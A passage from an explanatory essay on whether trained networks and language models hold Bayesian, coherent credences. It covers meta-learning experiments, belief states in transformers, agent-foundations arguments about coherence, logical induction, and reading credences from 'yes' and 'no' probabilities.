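The same four tosses followed by another head have an average probability of $\frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{30}$. The optimal forecast for heads on the fifth toss is this number divided by the average probability of the four tosses alone, $\frac{1}{20}$, which gives 2/3. In general, a particular sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads has an average probability of $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and the same division gives a forecast of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for heads on the next toss.

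The predictor only has to match the frequencies in its training data, which it can do without the formula. Out of 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 begin with heads, heads, tails, heads, and about 2,000 of those continue with heads. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among the 3,000 because they are more likely to produce that opening. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as already filtered by Bayes' rule.

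| Forecast of heads after three heads in four | Average log loss on the fifth toss |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2/3 | 0.637 |
| 3/4 | 0.654 |

A forecast of 3/4 matches the tosses so far, but it is too confident, since three heads in four is often partly luck.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict coin tosses. Such a network reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Theirs had 20 memory cells and was trained on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. An exact Bayesian forecaster for this problem needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails and tails-heads leave it in the same state. When the researchers plotted the network's memory after training, they found a grid that closely resembled those counts.

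### Networks against exact answers

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the Bayesian answer exactly. In ten tasks, recurrent networks predicted the next coin flip, the next of three possible outcomes, or the next draw from a continuous distribution. In the other four, they chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. Each task's networks varied early in training but converged until their behaviour was "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayesian solution.

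Three of the coin tasks differed only in the prior, so they are a good check on where a network's prior comes from. In one, the prior favoured coins that rarely land heads, with an average chance of heads of 1/6. After three heads in four tosses, the Bayesian forecast is then 0.4, compared with 2/3 under a uniform prior. If a network's prior comes from its training, networks of the same design that trained on different coins should give different forecasts after the same four tosses, and each should match the Bayesian forecast for the coins it trained on.

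Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks reached their answers in a Bayesian way. To compare them with the exact Bayesian system, they trained another network to translate one system's memory states into the other's, and checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating from the trained networks to the Bayesian system worked well, but translating in the other direction sometimes failed. They suspected that a network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads separately even though it makes the same forecast after both. That doesn't count against conditionalisation as a description, because the norm concerns the credences a believer ends up with, not how it reaches them.

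They also found that the memory states of *untrained* networks, though not their outputs, often matched the Bayesian states about as closely as those of trained networks did. A large random network tends to give each input history its own state, so an observer can recover almost anything about the history from that state. Finding a credence in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

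These were tiny networks trained on specially designed tasks. Xie and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. GPT-3, a large model at the time, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without having been trained to do so. Xie and colleagues proposed that this ability comes from predicting documents. On their account, a document usually keeps to one underlying concept, so a model that infers the concept from the opening sentences will predict the later ones better. Given a prompt full of examples, the model likewise infers the concept they share. On a small artificial dataset with this structure, both recurrent networks and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, learned from examples in context.

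Some of their results look less Bayesian. Performance depended on the order of the examples, and in some cases the models did better with no examples. Order can't matter for the coin forecaster, but the order of sentences in a document carries information, so a Bayesian whose prior came from documents might reasonably be sensitive to it.

The derivation seems not to cover language models, because nobody draws tasks at random when training a model on text from the internet. Ortega and colleagues argue that it may apply anyway. A predictor with finitely many memory states, reading an endless stream, must return to at least one of those states again and again. If the stream is cut at each return, every piece starts with the predictor in the same state, while the source of the stream may be in a different state each time. The pieces are like sequences from different tasks, with the source's state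 at the start of each piece playing the part of $\theta$. They add that designers can't easily control what a network learns in this way.

Since then, researchers have repeated the comparison with transformers on harder problems. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that, on a mixture of two families of task, a transformer's error closely followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor as examples accumulated. With enough examples, it approached the error of an oracle given the right family from the start. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarises work by Reuter and colleagues, who gave transformers the more demanding task of producing a whole probability distribution over the hidden quantities in standard statistical models. The transformers' answers often matched or came close to those of slow, high-quality Bayesian methods,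 on both real and artificial data.

A sceptic could still say that the networks memorised patterns or learned shortcuts that happen to agree with Bayes' rule. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) raises this objection to earlier work and describes a test to meet it, with an exact posterior for every forecast and far too many possible hypotheses for a network to memorise. If a shortcut agreed with conditionalisation in every case, conditionalisation would still describe the network. The objection therefore matters here mainly because a shortcut may fail on cases that nobody tested.

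### Belief states inside transformers

Other researchers have looked for Bayesian credences in the internal activity of transformers. They train the transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a machine that emits a symbol each time it moves between internal states that an observer can't see. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats.

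Suppose two observers join at an unknown point in the cycle. The first sees 0 and then 1, so she knows the random bit is next. The second sees 1 and then 0. Either the 0 was the random bit and another 0 is next, or the 1 was the random bit and another 1 is next, and these are equally probable. Both observers therefore have credence 0.5 that the next symbol is 0. But if it is 0, the first observer will know that the symbol after it is 0, and the second will know that it is 1. A predictor that remembered only the 0.5 could not distinguish these cases, so it would predict that later symbol less well. To predict as well as possible, a predictor has to track its credences across all the possible hidden states, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state, and update them by Bayes' rule.

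The researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by machines with three to five hidden states. For each input, they calculated the correct belief state and fitted a linear map from the network's activity to that state. For one three-state machine, called Mess3, the correct belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from 64 numbers in the network's last layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared for the 80 per cent of inputs that the researchers had held back from the fitting, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. These controls address much of the worry about untrained networks.

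In another process, which has 36 distinct belief states, many of those states lead to the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the belief states predicted distances in the transformer's representation very well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), while distances between forecasts predicted them poorly (0.31). This suggests that the transformer represented more than its forecasts for the next symbol. Information about the belief states was spread over several layers, and the researchers could recover it only by combining them all.

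Shai and colleagues had shown that the belief states were present, but they hadn't tested whether the networks contained a mechanism for Bayesian updating. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer to find out. Conditionalisation works step by step, and each update starts from the result of the previous one. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier symbols, processes them in parallel and adds up what it collects. In the networks they studied, attention started from the prior over hidden states and added, for each earlier symbol, the correction that symbol would justify on its own.

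Adding corrections is not the same as conditionalising. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.5 in rain might receive two independent signals, each of which alone would raise her credence to 0.8. If she adds the two corrections of 0.3, she gets 1.1, which isn't a probability. Conditionalising on both signals gives 16/17, or about 0.94. In the transformer, a later component that processes each position separately converted the sums into approximately the right belief states.

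The theory also predicted where a network would fail. In a Mess3 machine, $x$ is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, and a symbol's influence is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ with every step into the past. If $x$ is 0.15, the factor is 0.55, and influence fades smoothly. If $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so a symbol that counts in favour of a state at one distance counts against it at the next. A single attention unit can't reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. As expected, networks with one unit formed incomplete belief states in these cases and predicted worse, and adding a second unit fixed the problem. The Bayesian description was therefore accurate only where the architecture could support it.

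### The optimum and what training finds

The single-unit network's failure is a case where one of the derivation's conditions does not hold. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* lists two conditions, that some setting of the network's weights produces the Bayesian predictor and that training finds it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also requires that what the network learned from its finite training data carries over to new data with negligible error. It calls the Bayesian conclusion a common assumption in the field, though one with experimental support. Ortega and colleagues themselves called the assumption that training finds the minimum "very strong".

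All the conditions are doubtful for a language model. Shai and colleagues note that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than a transformer has, so the network could hold it only in compressed form. A low pretraining loss also doesn't guarantee good updating. Xie and colleagues found that larger models learned better from examples in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss.

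Part of the reason may be that the excess loss is an average. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the right forecast after it is 0.9. Forecasting 0.5 instead adds less than a millionth to a network's average loss. Training therefore does very little to correct the error, and a researcher who looked only at the loss would not notice it.

An experiment on a flight-booking task shows how wide the gap can be in a real language model. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of Gemma-2 9B. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user with fixed but hidden preferences about features such as price and number of stops, and then learned which flight the user preferred. A version trained on users' actual choices, as in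 the derivation, matched the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant 69 per cent of the time, compared with about a third, or roughly chance, for the original model. A version trained directly on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations reached 84 per cent.

With unlimited data and perfect training, the actual choices should have been enough to produce Bayesian forecasts. The version trained on them improved a great deal but still fell well short. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, since the assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, which needn't be the one the user is most likely to pick. But the result is also what one would expect if training moves a model towards the optimum without reaching it. General-purpose models also depart from the ideal. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B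 answered the same question repeatedly, its answer probabilities drifted at first in a way that a Bayesian's would not, although they later settled.

Fine-tuning from human ratings raises a separate difficulty, because it rewards answers that people like. There is no reason to expect even perfect optimisation for that reward to produce the posterior predictive distribution.

### Unfamiliar cases

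Even a network that reached the optimum would be optimal only for the tasks it trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about in-context learning, which can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions in its training mixture.

Suppose the designer draws three coins from the even range of biases, gets chances of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and trains the network on only those three. The network is then given a new coin's record of 95 heads in 100 tosses. A Bayesian who is certain that only the three training coins exist will forecast heads at 0.80, and no further evidence can raise her forecast above that. A Bayesian with the even prior will forecast 96/102, or about 0.94. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) calls these the memorising and the generalising schemes, and reports that several research groups have asked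 which of them trained transformers adopt.

Both forecasters are coherent and conditionalise. Strictly, the derivation favours the one who will do worse with the new coin, because her forecasts have the lowest possible loss on the training data. A network that generalised from three coins to the whole range would do so because of its architecture or the way it trained, not because of the theorem.

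Sequences that never occur in training contribute nothing to the loss, so the derivation doesn't favour any forecast on them. Some networks still do well beyond their training. In illustrative runs, Mikulik and colleagues' networks stayed close to the Bayesian answer for 30 steps after training on 20, and Reuter and colleagues' transformers often stayed close when the test data came from a different source. These experimental results are encouraging, but they don't follow from the mathematics, so anyone who expects them to continue is relying on her own inductive bias.

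### Strings and propositions

The derivation is about strings of symbols. In the coin experiments this makes no difference, because "the next toss lands heads" and "the next symbol is H" are the same event. But text is usually about something else, so the probability that the next word is "yes" is not the same as the probability that it will rain.

Over strings, a language model is coherent whether or not it has learned anything, because its probabilities for the next token always sum to 1. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

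$$P(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1 \ldots x_{n-1})$$

Ortega and colleagues note that fixing all these conditional probabilities determines a single distribution over sequences. Even a model with random weights has such a distribution. Nobody could make a Dutch book against it with bets on what text it will produce, if the bets were priced at its own probabilities.

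Coherent probabilities over strings do not guarantee coherent credences about the weather. "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" are different contexts, and the axioms for strings do not constrain how the probability of "yes" after one relates to its probability after the other. The model could give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after both questions without violating any axiom about text.

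Training on prediction would remove the mismatch under favourable conditions. Suppose every answer in the training text is true, and people ask the two questions on the same kinds of day. The frequency of "yes" after the first question then equals the frequency of rain. After the second question, it equals the frequency of dry weather, so the two frequencies sum to 1. An ideal predictor of this text would therefore give coherent answers about the weather.

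Now suppose the answers are opinions, and 60 per cent of authors reply "yes" when asked about rain, perhaps because the question brings rain to mind. When asked about dry weather, 60 per cent also reply "yes". The ideal predictor of these answers gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time, the same pair of numbers as the incoherent forecaster with the two bets. Its average log loss is 0.673 per answer. Moving to the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5 would raise the loss to 0.693, so training would push it back to 0.6 and 0.6.

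This result is compatible with the accuracy argument, on which 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 whatever the weather. That argument concerns accuracy about the weather, whereas training rewards accuracy about what people wrote. The predictor's numbers are good credences about people's replies, and they become incoherent only when we treat them as credences about rain.

A defender of the descriptive view could object that the wording of a question is evidence. If people tend to ask about rain when the sky is dark and about dry weather when it is clear, a good predictor should respond to the difference. The two credences of 0.6 would then be based on different evidence, so they wouldn't conflict. This objection is fair when the wording is a sign of the weather, but it doesn't apply to the opinionated authors, whose replies vary with the wording even when the sky is the same.

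A better defence starts from the belief states, since the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied tracked the hidden source of the symbols as well as the next symbol. The hidden source of human text includes both the weather and writers' opinions about it. A very good predictor might therefore have coherent credences about rain somewhere in its internal activity, and combine them with what it has learned about people to predict what they will write. Its answers would then be incoherent because it was accurately predicting what people with incoherent credences write.

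The derivation allows this but does not require it. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden machines could generate the same stream of symbols, and that an optimal predictor needs to distinguish pasts only when they lead to different futures. For a model of human text, those futures are continuations of the text. If what people write about some subject depends entirely on a shared misconception, a perfect predictor must track the misconception but needs no credence about the facts.

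## The view that capable agents lose their exploitable incoherence

A network trained only to predict text is not penalized for giving "yes" a probability of 0.6 both when asked whether it will rain and when asked whether it will stay dry, if that is how people answer. An agent that bet money using those two probabilities could lose some every day. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety that studies how any powerful agent would have to reason, argue that a capable agent should therefore end up looking coherent, whatever credences it started with. Their argument is that incoherent credences permit sure losses, as the Dutch book theorem shows, and that training, competition or the agent's own self-correction tends to remove such losses.

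### The selection argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this view in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He claimed that an agent must act as if it had a probability distribution, updated it by Bayes' rule and chose whatever it expected to be best by its own values. Otherwise others can exploit it, so that it gives up resources and gets nothing it values in return. In a market, rivals have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, which pushes the agent to become more rational. Natural selection puts similar pressure on species whose competitors take advantage of them. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting. Omohundro thought that an AI system able to examine and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove it, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

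*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a more careful version. It doesn't require the agent to have heard of coherence, only that the agent or its programmers notice particular occasions when it wasted money, or that a training process rewards it less on those occasions. Yudkowsky concludes that such an agent will appear coherent, in the sense that people won't be able to predict any large violation of coherence. A violation simple enough for a human to foresee is also easy for the agent to find, and one big enough to be worth our notice probably harms the agent enough to be worth fixing.

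A program might trade weather contracts using the incoherent forecaster's credences, 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Every day it buys a bet on each for 60, gets 100 back in total and loses 20. If its developers train it on its profits, the training will push it away from buying both bets at that price. That prediction seems right, but it depends on several premises about the agent and its surroundings, since the Dutch book theorem guarantees only that a losing set of bets exists.

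### What the theorem leaves out

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that an agent that is exploitable in theory may not be exploited much in practice. A bookmaker would have to find the incoherence first, which sometimes requires knowing a difficult logical truth. But incoherence can also cause losses without a bookmaker. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. She might spend 60 on a cover that saves 100 worth of hay if it rains, and another 60 on irrigation that saves 100 worth of vegetables if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, she has spent 120 to save 100. An AI system would have to face such choices during training or in use before the losses could push its credences toward coherence.

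The agent also has to accept each bet separately, at the price the theorem assumes. The man who needed his bus fare would take either of two bets but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a less obvious problem, which Brian Hedden raised in 2013. The argument treats a bet as fair if its expected value is zero, and it calculates that value by taking the credence in no rain to be 1 minus the credence in rain. But the trading program's credence in no rain is 0.6, not 0.4. If it used its actual credences, the expected value of paying 60 for the rain contract would be

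$$0.6 \times 40 - 0.6 \times 60 = -12$$

and it would refuse. The most it would pay is 50, where the possible gain and the possible loss are equal. Two contracts at 50 cost 100, which is exactly what they return. The program's credences are as incoherent as ever, but nobody can take its money with these two contracts.

Next, the loss has to exceed the cost of the repair. If the program meets the losing pair only once in a thousand days, its average loss is 0.02 a day, so a daily check that costs 0.05 isn't worth running. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of propositions. A system with credences in 10,000 propositions has about 50 million pairs to compare, and comparing pairs would miss conflicts that involve three or more propositions. Yudkowsky accepts that some incoherence may survive because it does the agent no harm. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that an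 agent with a limited understanding of itself might judge it too dangerous to rebuild itself as a rational one, since it could permanently lose some of its values.

Finally, the argument requires that the repair produce coherence. The trading program could learn never to buy both contracts for the same day, or it could stop trading weather contracts. Either change would end the losses, but the program would still assign 0.6 to both rain and no rain if asked. Yudkowsky could reply that he was predicting how agents appear, and that the program now appears coherent to anyone who sees only its trades. That reply is fair, but it limits what a researcher can infer from the argument about credences read from a model's answers to questions.

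Yudkowsky himself points out another loophole: a training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable system and still be certain to miss some kind of incoherence. Pretraining on people's incoherent answers looks like such a process. He adds that a system able to modify itself might still remove the incoherence its training missed. But an ordinary language model doesn't rewrite its own weights, so the correction would have to come from later training.

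### The dispute over coherence theorems

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable agents to maximise expected utility as well as have coherent credences. Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome, and an agent maximises expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by its credences. People who make this prediction often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't do this will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this.

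Thornley reviewed the theorems usually cited for this view. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, but their theorem isn't about losses. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses but constrain only credences, so an agent could have coherent credences and still have preferences that no utility function fits.

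Thornley most doubts completeness, the axiom that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

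Her preferences allow her to make trades that leave her a dollar poorer, but they don't force her to. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. She can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Thornley proves that she can always follow this policy without acting against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can think ahead. The policy protects her against every scheme of this kind, so the threat of exploitation gives her no reason to fill the gap.

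Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that coherence theorems do exist, and he proved a small one. It concerns an agent that has a price for switching from any situation to any other and never loses money overall on a round trip. If the agent would pay to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, and pay again to go from there to San Jose, it must demand payment to return to Berkeley. Otherwise it would end up where it started with less money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because Shah's agent has a price for every switch.

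Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he found that sense odd because every theorem has assumptions and an English summary always leaves some out. He also thought the complaint about completeness was old, since he had already argued that coherence arguments can't show that an agent must have preferences at all. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. By the end, Shah and Thornley agreed about what the theorems show and disagreed mainly about whether anyone had misdescribed them.

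The prediction can also be a matter of degree. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that coherence arguments reveal a pressure on advanced AI systems. Such a pressure can exist even if some systems remain incoherent.

Thornley seems right that the theorems don't establish the larger prediction. He doesn't dispute the Dutch book theorem, so the selection argument about credences is still available, though it still depends on all its premises. But his policy suggests a problem for that argument too. The woman with the egg protects herself by adopting a rule about her choices, without changing her preferences. The trading program could similarly stop its losses without changing its credences.

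### Certainty in every logical truth

Even an agent under intense pressure to avoid losses couldn't become fully coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent can't be less confident of a consequence than of what entails it, so it must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the agent's credence in it must be 0. Most of us would give the claim a credence of 0.1, which violates the axioms in either case.

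One could calculate this digit, but the requirement covers every logical truth, and no program can decide in general whether a sentence is one. Even where a method exists, it may be too slow to use. For a formula built from 300 simple statements, trying every combination of true and false means checking about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

Conditionalisation doesn't help here, because it tells a believer how to change her credences when she learns something about the world. Someone who works out a digit of π has thought for longer without observing anything new, whereas a coherent believer would already have been certain of the digit.

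The betting argument also sets a much higher standard here than it did for the weather. Suppose the digit is 7, and a reasoner with credence 0.1 that it is 7 accepts 10 in return for agreeing to pay 100 if it is. She is certain to lose 90. The bookmaker can guarantee this loss because he has done a calculation that she hasn't, not because her opinions conflict in a way she could have noticed by reflecting on them. To be safe from every such bet, she would have to be logically omniscient, that is, certain of every logical truth.

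Limited thinking time can also make a good reasoner look incoherent. In an example from Arbital, $A$ is a theorem and $B$ is a lemma that helps to prove it. Asked about $A$ alone, an agent might say 0.3. Asked a little later about $A$ and $B$ together, it might say 0.5, because the mention of $B$ suggested a way to prove $A$. An observer would see the agent give a conjunction a higher credence than one of its parts, although the agent never held both opinions at once. Yudkowsky suspects that there is some weaker standard that advanced agents would obey strictly, but he admits that much of its detail is still missing.

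### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a candidate. They imagine a reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises its probabilities each day, while a slow mechanical process proves theorems. The reasoner's probability for the sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, written $P_n(\phi)$, is also the price in dollars at which anyone may buy or sell a share that day. The share is worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false.

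Traders then try to make money from the reasoner. A trader is any strategy whose computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. It exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit, counting every outcome that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it. This condition is weaker than the old ban on Dutch books because it considers only bets that can be computed within that time limit and allows a trader to win a limited sum.

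Suppose a computer program takes a number and returns another, but nobody has had time to run it. For each number $n$, the claims that the program returns 0 and that it returns 1 can't both be true. If a reasoner prices each claim at 60 cents, a trader can sell it one share of each for a total of 1.20 dollars and later pay out at most 1 dollar. A trader who can repeat this for one number after another gains at least 20 cents each time, so the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore stop making this mistake without waiting to see what the program returns. But if it makes the mistake for only the first thousand numbers, this trader's guaranteed profit is 200 dollars, which the logical induction criterion allows.

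A similar argument applies to the digits of π. If no efficient method predicts them, a reasoner that kept paying 15 cents for shares in "the $n$th digit is a 7" would steadily lose money to a trader who sold it those shares. To avoid this, its price must settle near 10 cents, the sensible answer that the probability axioms forbade.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer could carry out such reasoning. Any single trader will make no trades at certain prices. Their algorithm combines the traders on an endless list into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. In the limit of infinite time, the reasoner's probabilities are coherent. They also become well calibrated, and the reasoner learns to trust its future opinions more than its present ones. A shorter companion paper, *A Formal Approach to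 the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), stresses that logical inductors learn to predict theorems before those theorems are proved.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the goal of a reasoner that approaches certainty in a true generalisation about all numbers as it checks more cases, because no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. They call their algorithm impractical, and it uses resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions deserve thought.

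### Predictions about a trained system

Logical induction is a much more reasonable standard than full coherence for anything with limited computing power, but it implies almost nothing about a system on a particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, because the traders' extra winnings would still be finite. So if a researcher put a thousand pairs of questions to a model, the answers wouldn't show whether it satisfies the criterion, even if every pair was incoherent or every pair was coherent. The guarantees also come with poor bounds on how long convergence takes, so nobody could say when the errors should have disappeared.

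It isn't clear what a "day" would be for a language model with fixed weights. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the time it spends reasoning before it answers, or the series of versions that a developer trains. The mathematics also gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one algorithm meets their criterion, but that algorithm sets its prices in response to a market of traders, and pretraining has no such market.

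Yudkowsky's prediction is easier to test because it applies to a system at a given moment. For example, a model might give 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, an error that anyone can foresee and can detect by adding the two numbers. If a very capable agent kept making this error even when it led to worse results for the agent, that would count against the prediction. His defenders could always answer that the agent wasn't yet "sufficiently optimized", so a fair test needs a measure of optimisation that doesn't depend on how coherent the agent is.

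The selection argument and logical induction together suggest that incoherence should fade first where errors recur, are easy to detect, and cause losses that the system's training penalises. A program trained on its profits from weather contracts should soon stop overpaying for a pair of contracts, one on rain and one on no rain. The same program could remain incoherent about elections for much longer if it never trades on them, and nobody should expect it ever to be certain of every digit of π.

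## The view that coherence norms bind some trained models, obeyed or not

The trading program that learned never to buy both weather contracts could keep assigning 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain without losing money. If those numbers are its beliefs, something still seems wrong with it, just as something would be wrong with a person who held the same beliefs but never gambled. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this criticism is fair for some language models but not for others.

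In the 2024 version of their paper, revised in November 2025, they conclude that models trained only to predict text are generally arational, like a toaster, because no norm of rationality applies to them. On this view, the probability axioms bind models fine-tuned for truthfulness as much as they bind people, so such a model would be irrational if it gave a thousand incoherent answers.

### Beliefs and the truth

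A language model might carry information that lets us know things without believing anything itself. A hiker can likewise learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, though the snow has no beliefs about animals. Knowing a fact involves believing it, but a model that reliably names Paris as the capital of France may not know that fact, so its reliability doesn't establish that it has beliefs.

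Hofweber and colleagues make the controversial assumption that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief. A man who imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant represents something false, but his imagining is not defective. If he believes it, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him a more confident cook. A state is therefore a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, meaning that falsity alone makes it defective.

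Pretraining sets a different standard, which is accurate prediction of text. A model that predicts the replies of the opinionated authors, and so gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both to a question about rain and to one about dry weather, meets that standard, and making it coherent would worsen its predictions. The same standard applies to a model that predicts text by building an internal picture of the world. If a false picture were simpler and helped the model learn the text better, nothing in the training would count against it. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) supports part of this with a statistical argument that standard training on text doesn't identify which sentences are true.

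The incoherence of the pretraining text matters less than it may seem. Hofweber and colleagues say that coherence norms apply to people because we learn from the world, which contains no contradictions. But we also learn a great deal from other people, who often contradict one another. If a woman's two uncles disagree about the family history, she still shouldn't believe both of them, because she is trying to find out what happened. The norm comes from that aim, which pretraining would not give a model even if the text were consistent.

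On their account, developers can give a model the aim in three ways. They can fine-tune it with human feedback that rewards true answers, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text they selected for being true. The selection has to be deliberate, since text that happens to be true gives the model's states no new function. Once truth is the standard, the accuracy theorem applies, and incoherent credences fall short of it because some coherent set is sure to be closer to the truth.

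### Reading a credence from "yes" and "no"

Hofweber and colleagues get from a model's token probabilities to a credence by asking it, "Is it the case that $p$?" Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and let $ds(p)$ be the total for those that dissent. The model's credence in $p$ is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose a researcher asks whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and then, in a separate query, whether it is *not* longer. The model's probabilities might be these:

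| | Longer ($p$) | Not longer (not-$p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Dissent | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Credence | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30 |

If the reply "yes" to the first question has a probability of 0.50, counting that word alone would put the credence too low. Counting every form of assent gives 0.60, which is still too low because a quarter of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 excludes those replies and gives 0.80. In practice, a researcher might count only "yes" and "no". If "no" has a probability of 0.12, this shortcut gives 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81.

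When determining a model's credence, Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that it is", which combine assent with a comment on the model's own confidence. If such comments helped to determine the credence, nobody could use the credence to check them. Hofweber and colleagues suggest a model that claims to be certain when its credence is only 0.6 breaks a further coherence norm.

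The two credences in the table sum to 1.10. If the Danube is longer, their Brier score is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$, and if it isn't, the score is 1.13. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 would have scored 0.125 and 1.125, which is better in both cases.

People can be too confident of both a claim and its negation, so a definition of credence has to allow for that. A critic might blame the definition used here and instead define the credence in not-$p$ as the share of dissent in the replies to the first question, 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. The two credences would then sum to 1 for every model, including one with random weights, and no model could violate a norm against incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues therefore treat a match between dissenting from $p$ and assenting to not-$p$ as something a rational believer should achieve, and they count its absence against the model's rationality.

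They write the match as $as(\text{not-}p) = ds(p)$, which isn't quite what the axioms require. Suppose the model had assented to the second question with probability 0.15, dissented with 0.45 and avoided it with 0.40. The equation would hold, but the credences would be 0.80 and 0.25, which sum to 1.05. The axioms require the credences, calculated after removing the evasive replies, to sum to 1.

A more serious worry is that the ratio might not measure belief at all. A model that tends to answer "yes" could also produce 0.80 and 0.30, and the excess would then come from that tendency. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers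 only what a model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

### What the raters reward

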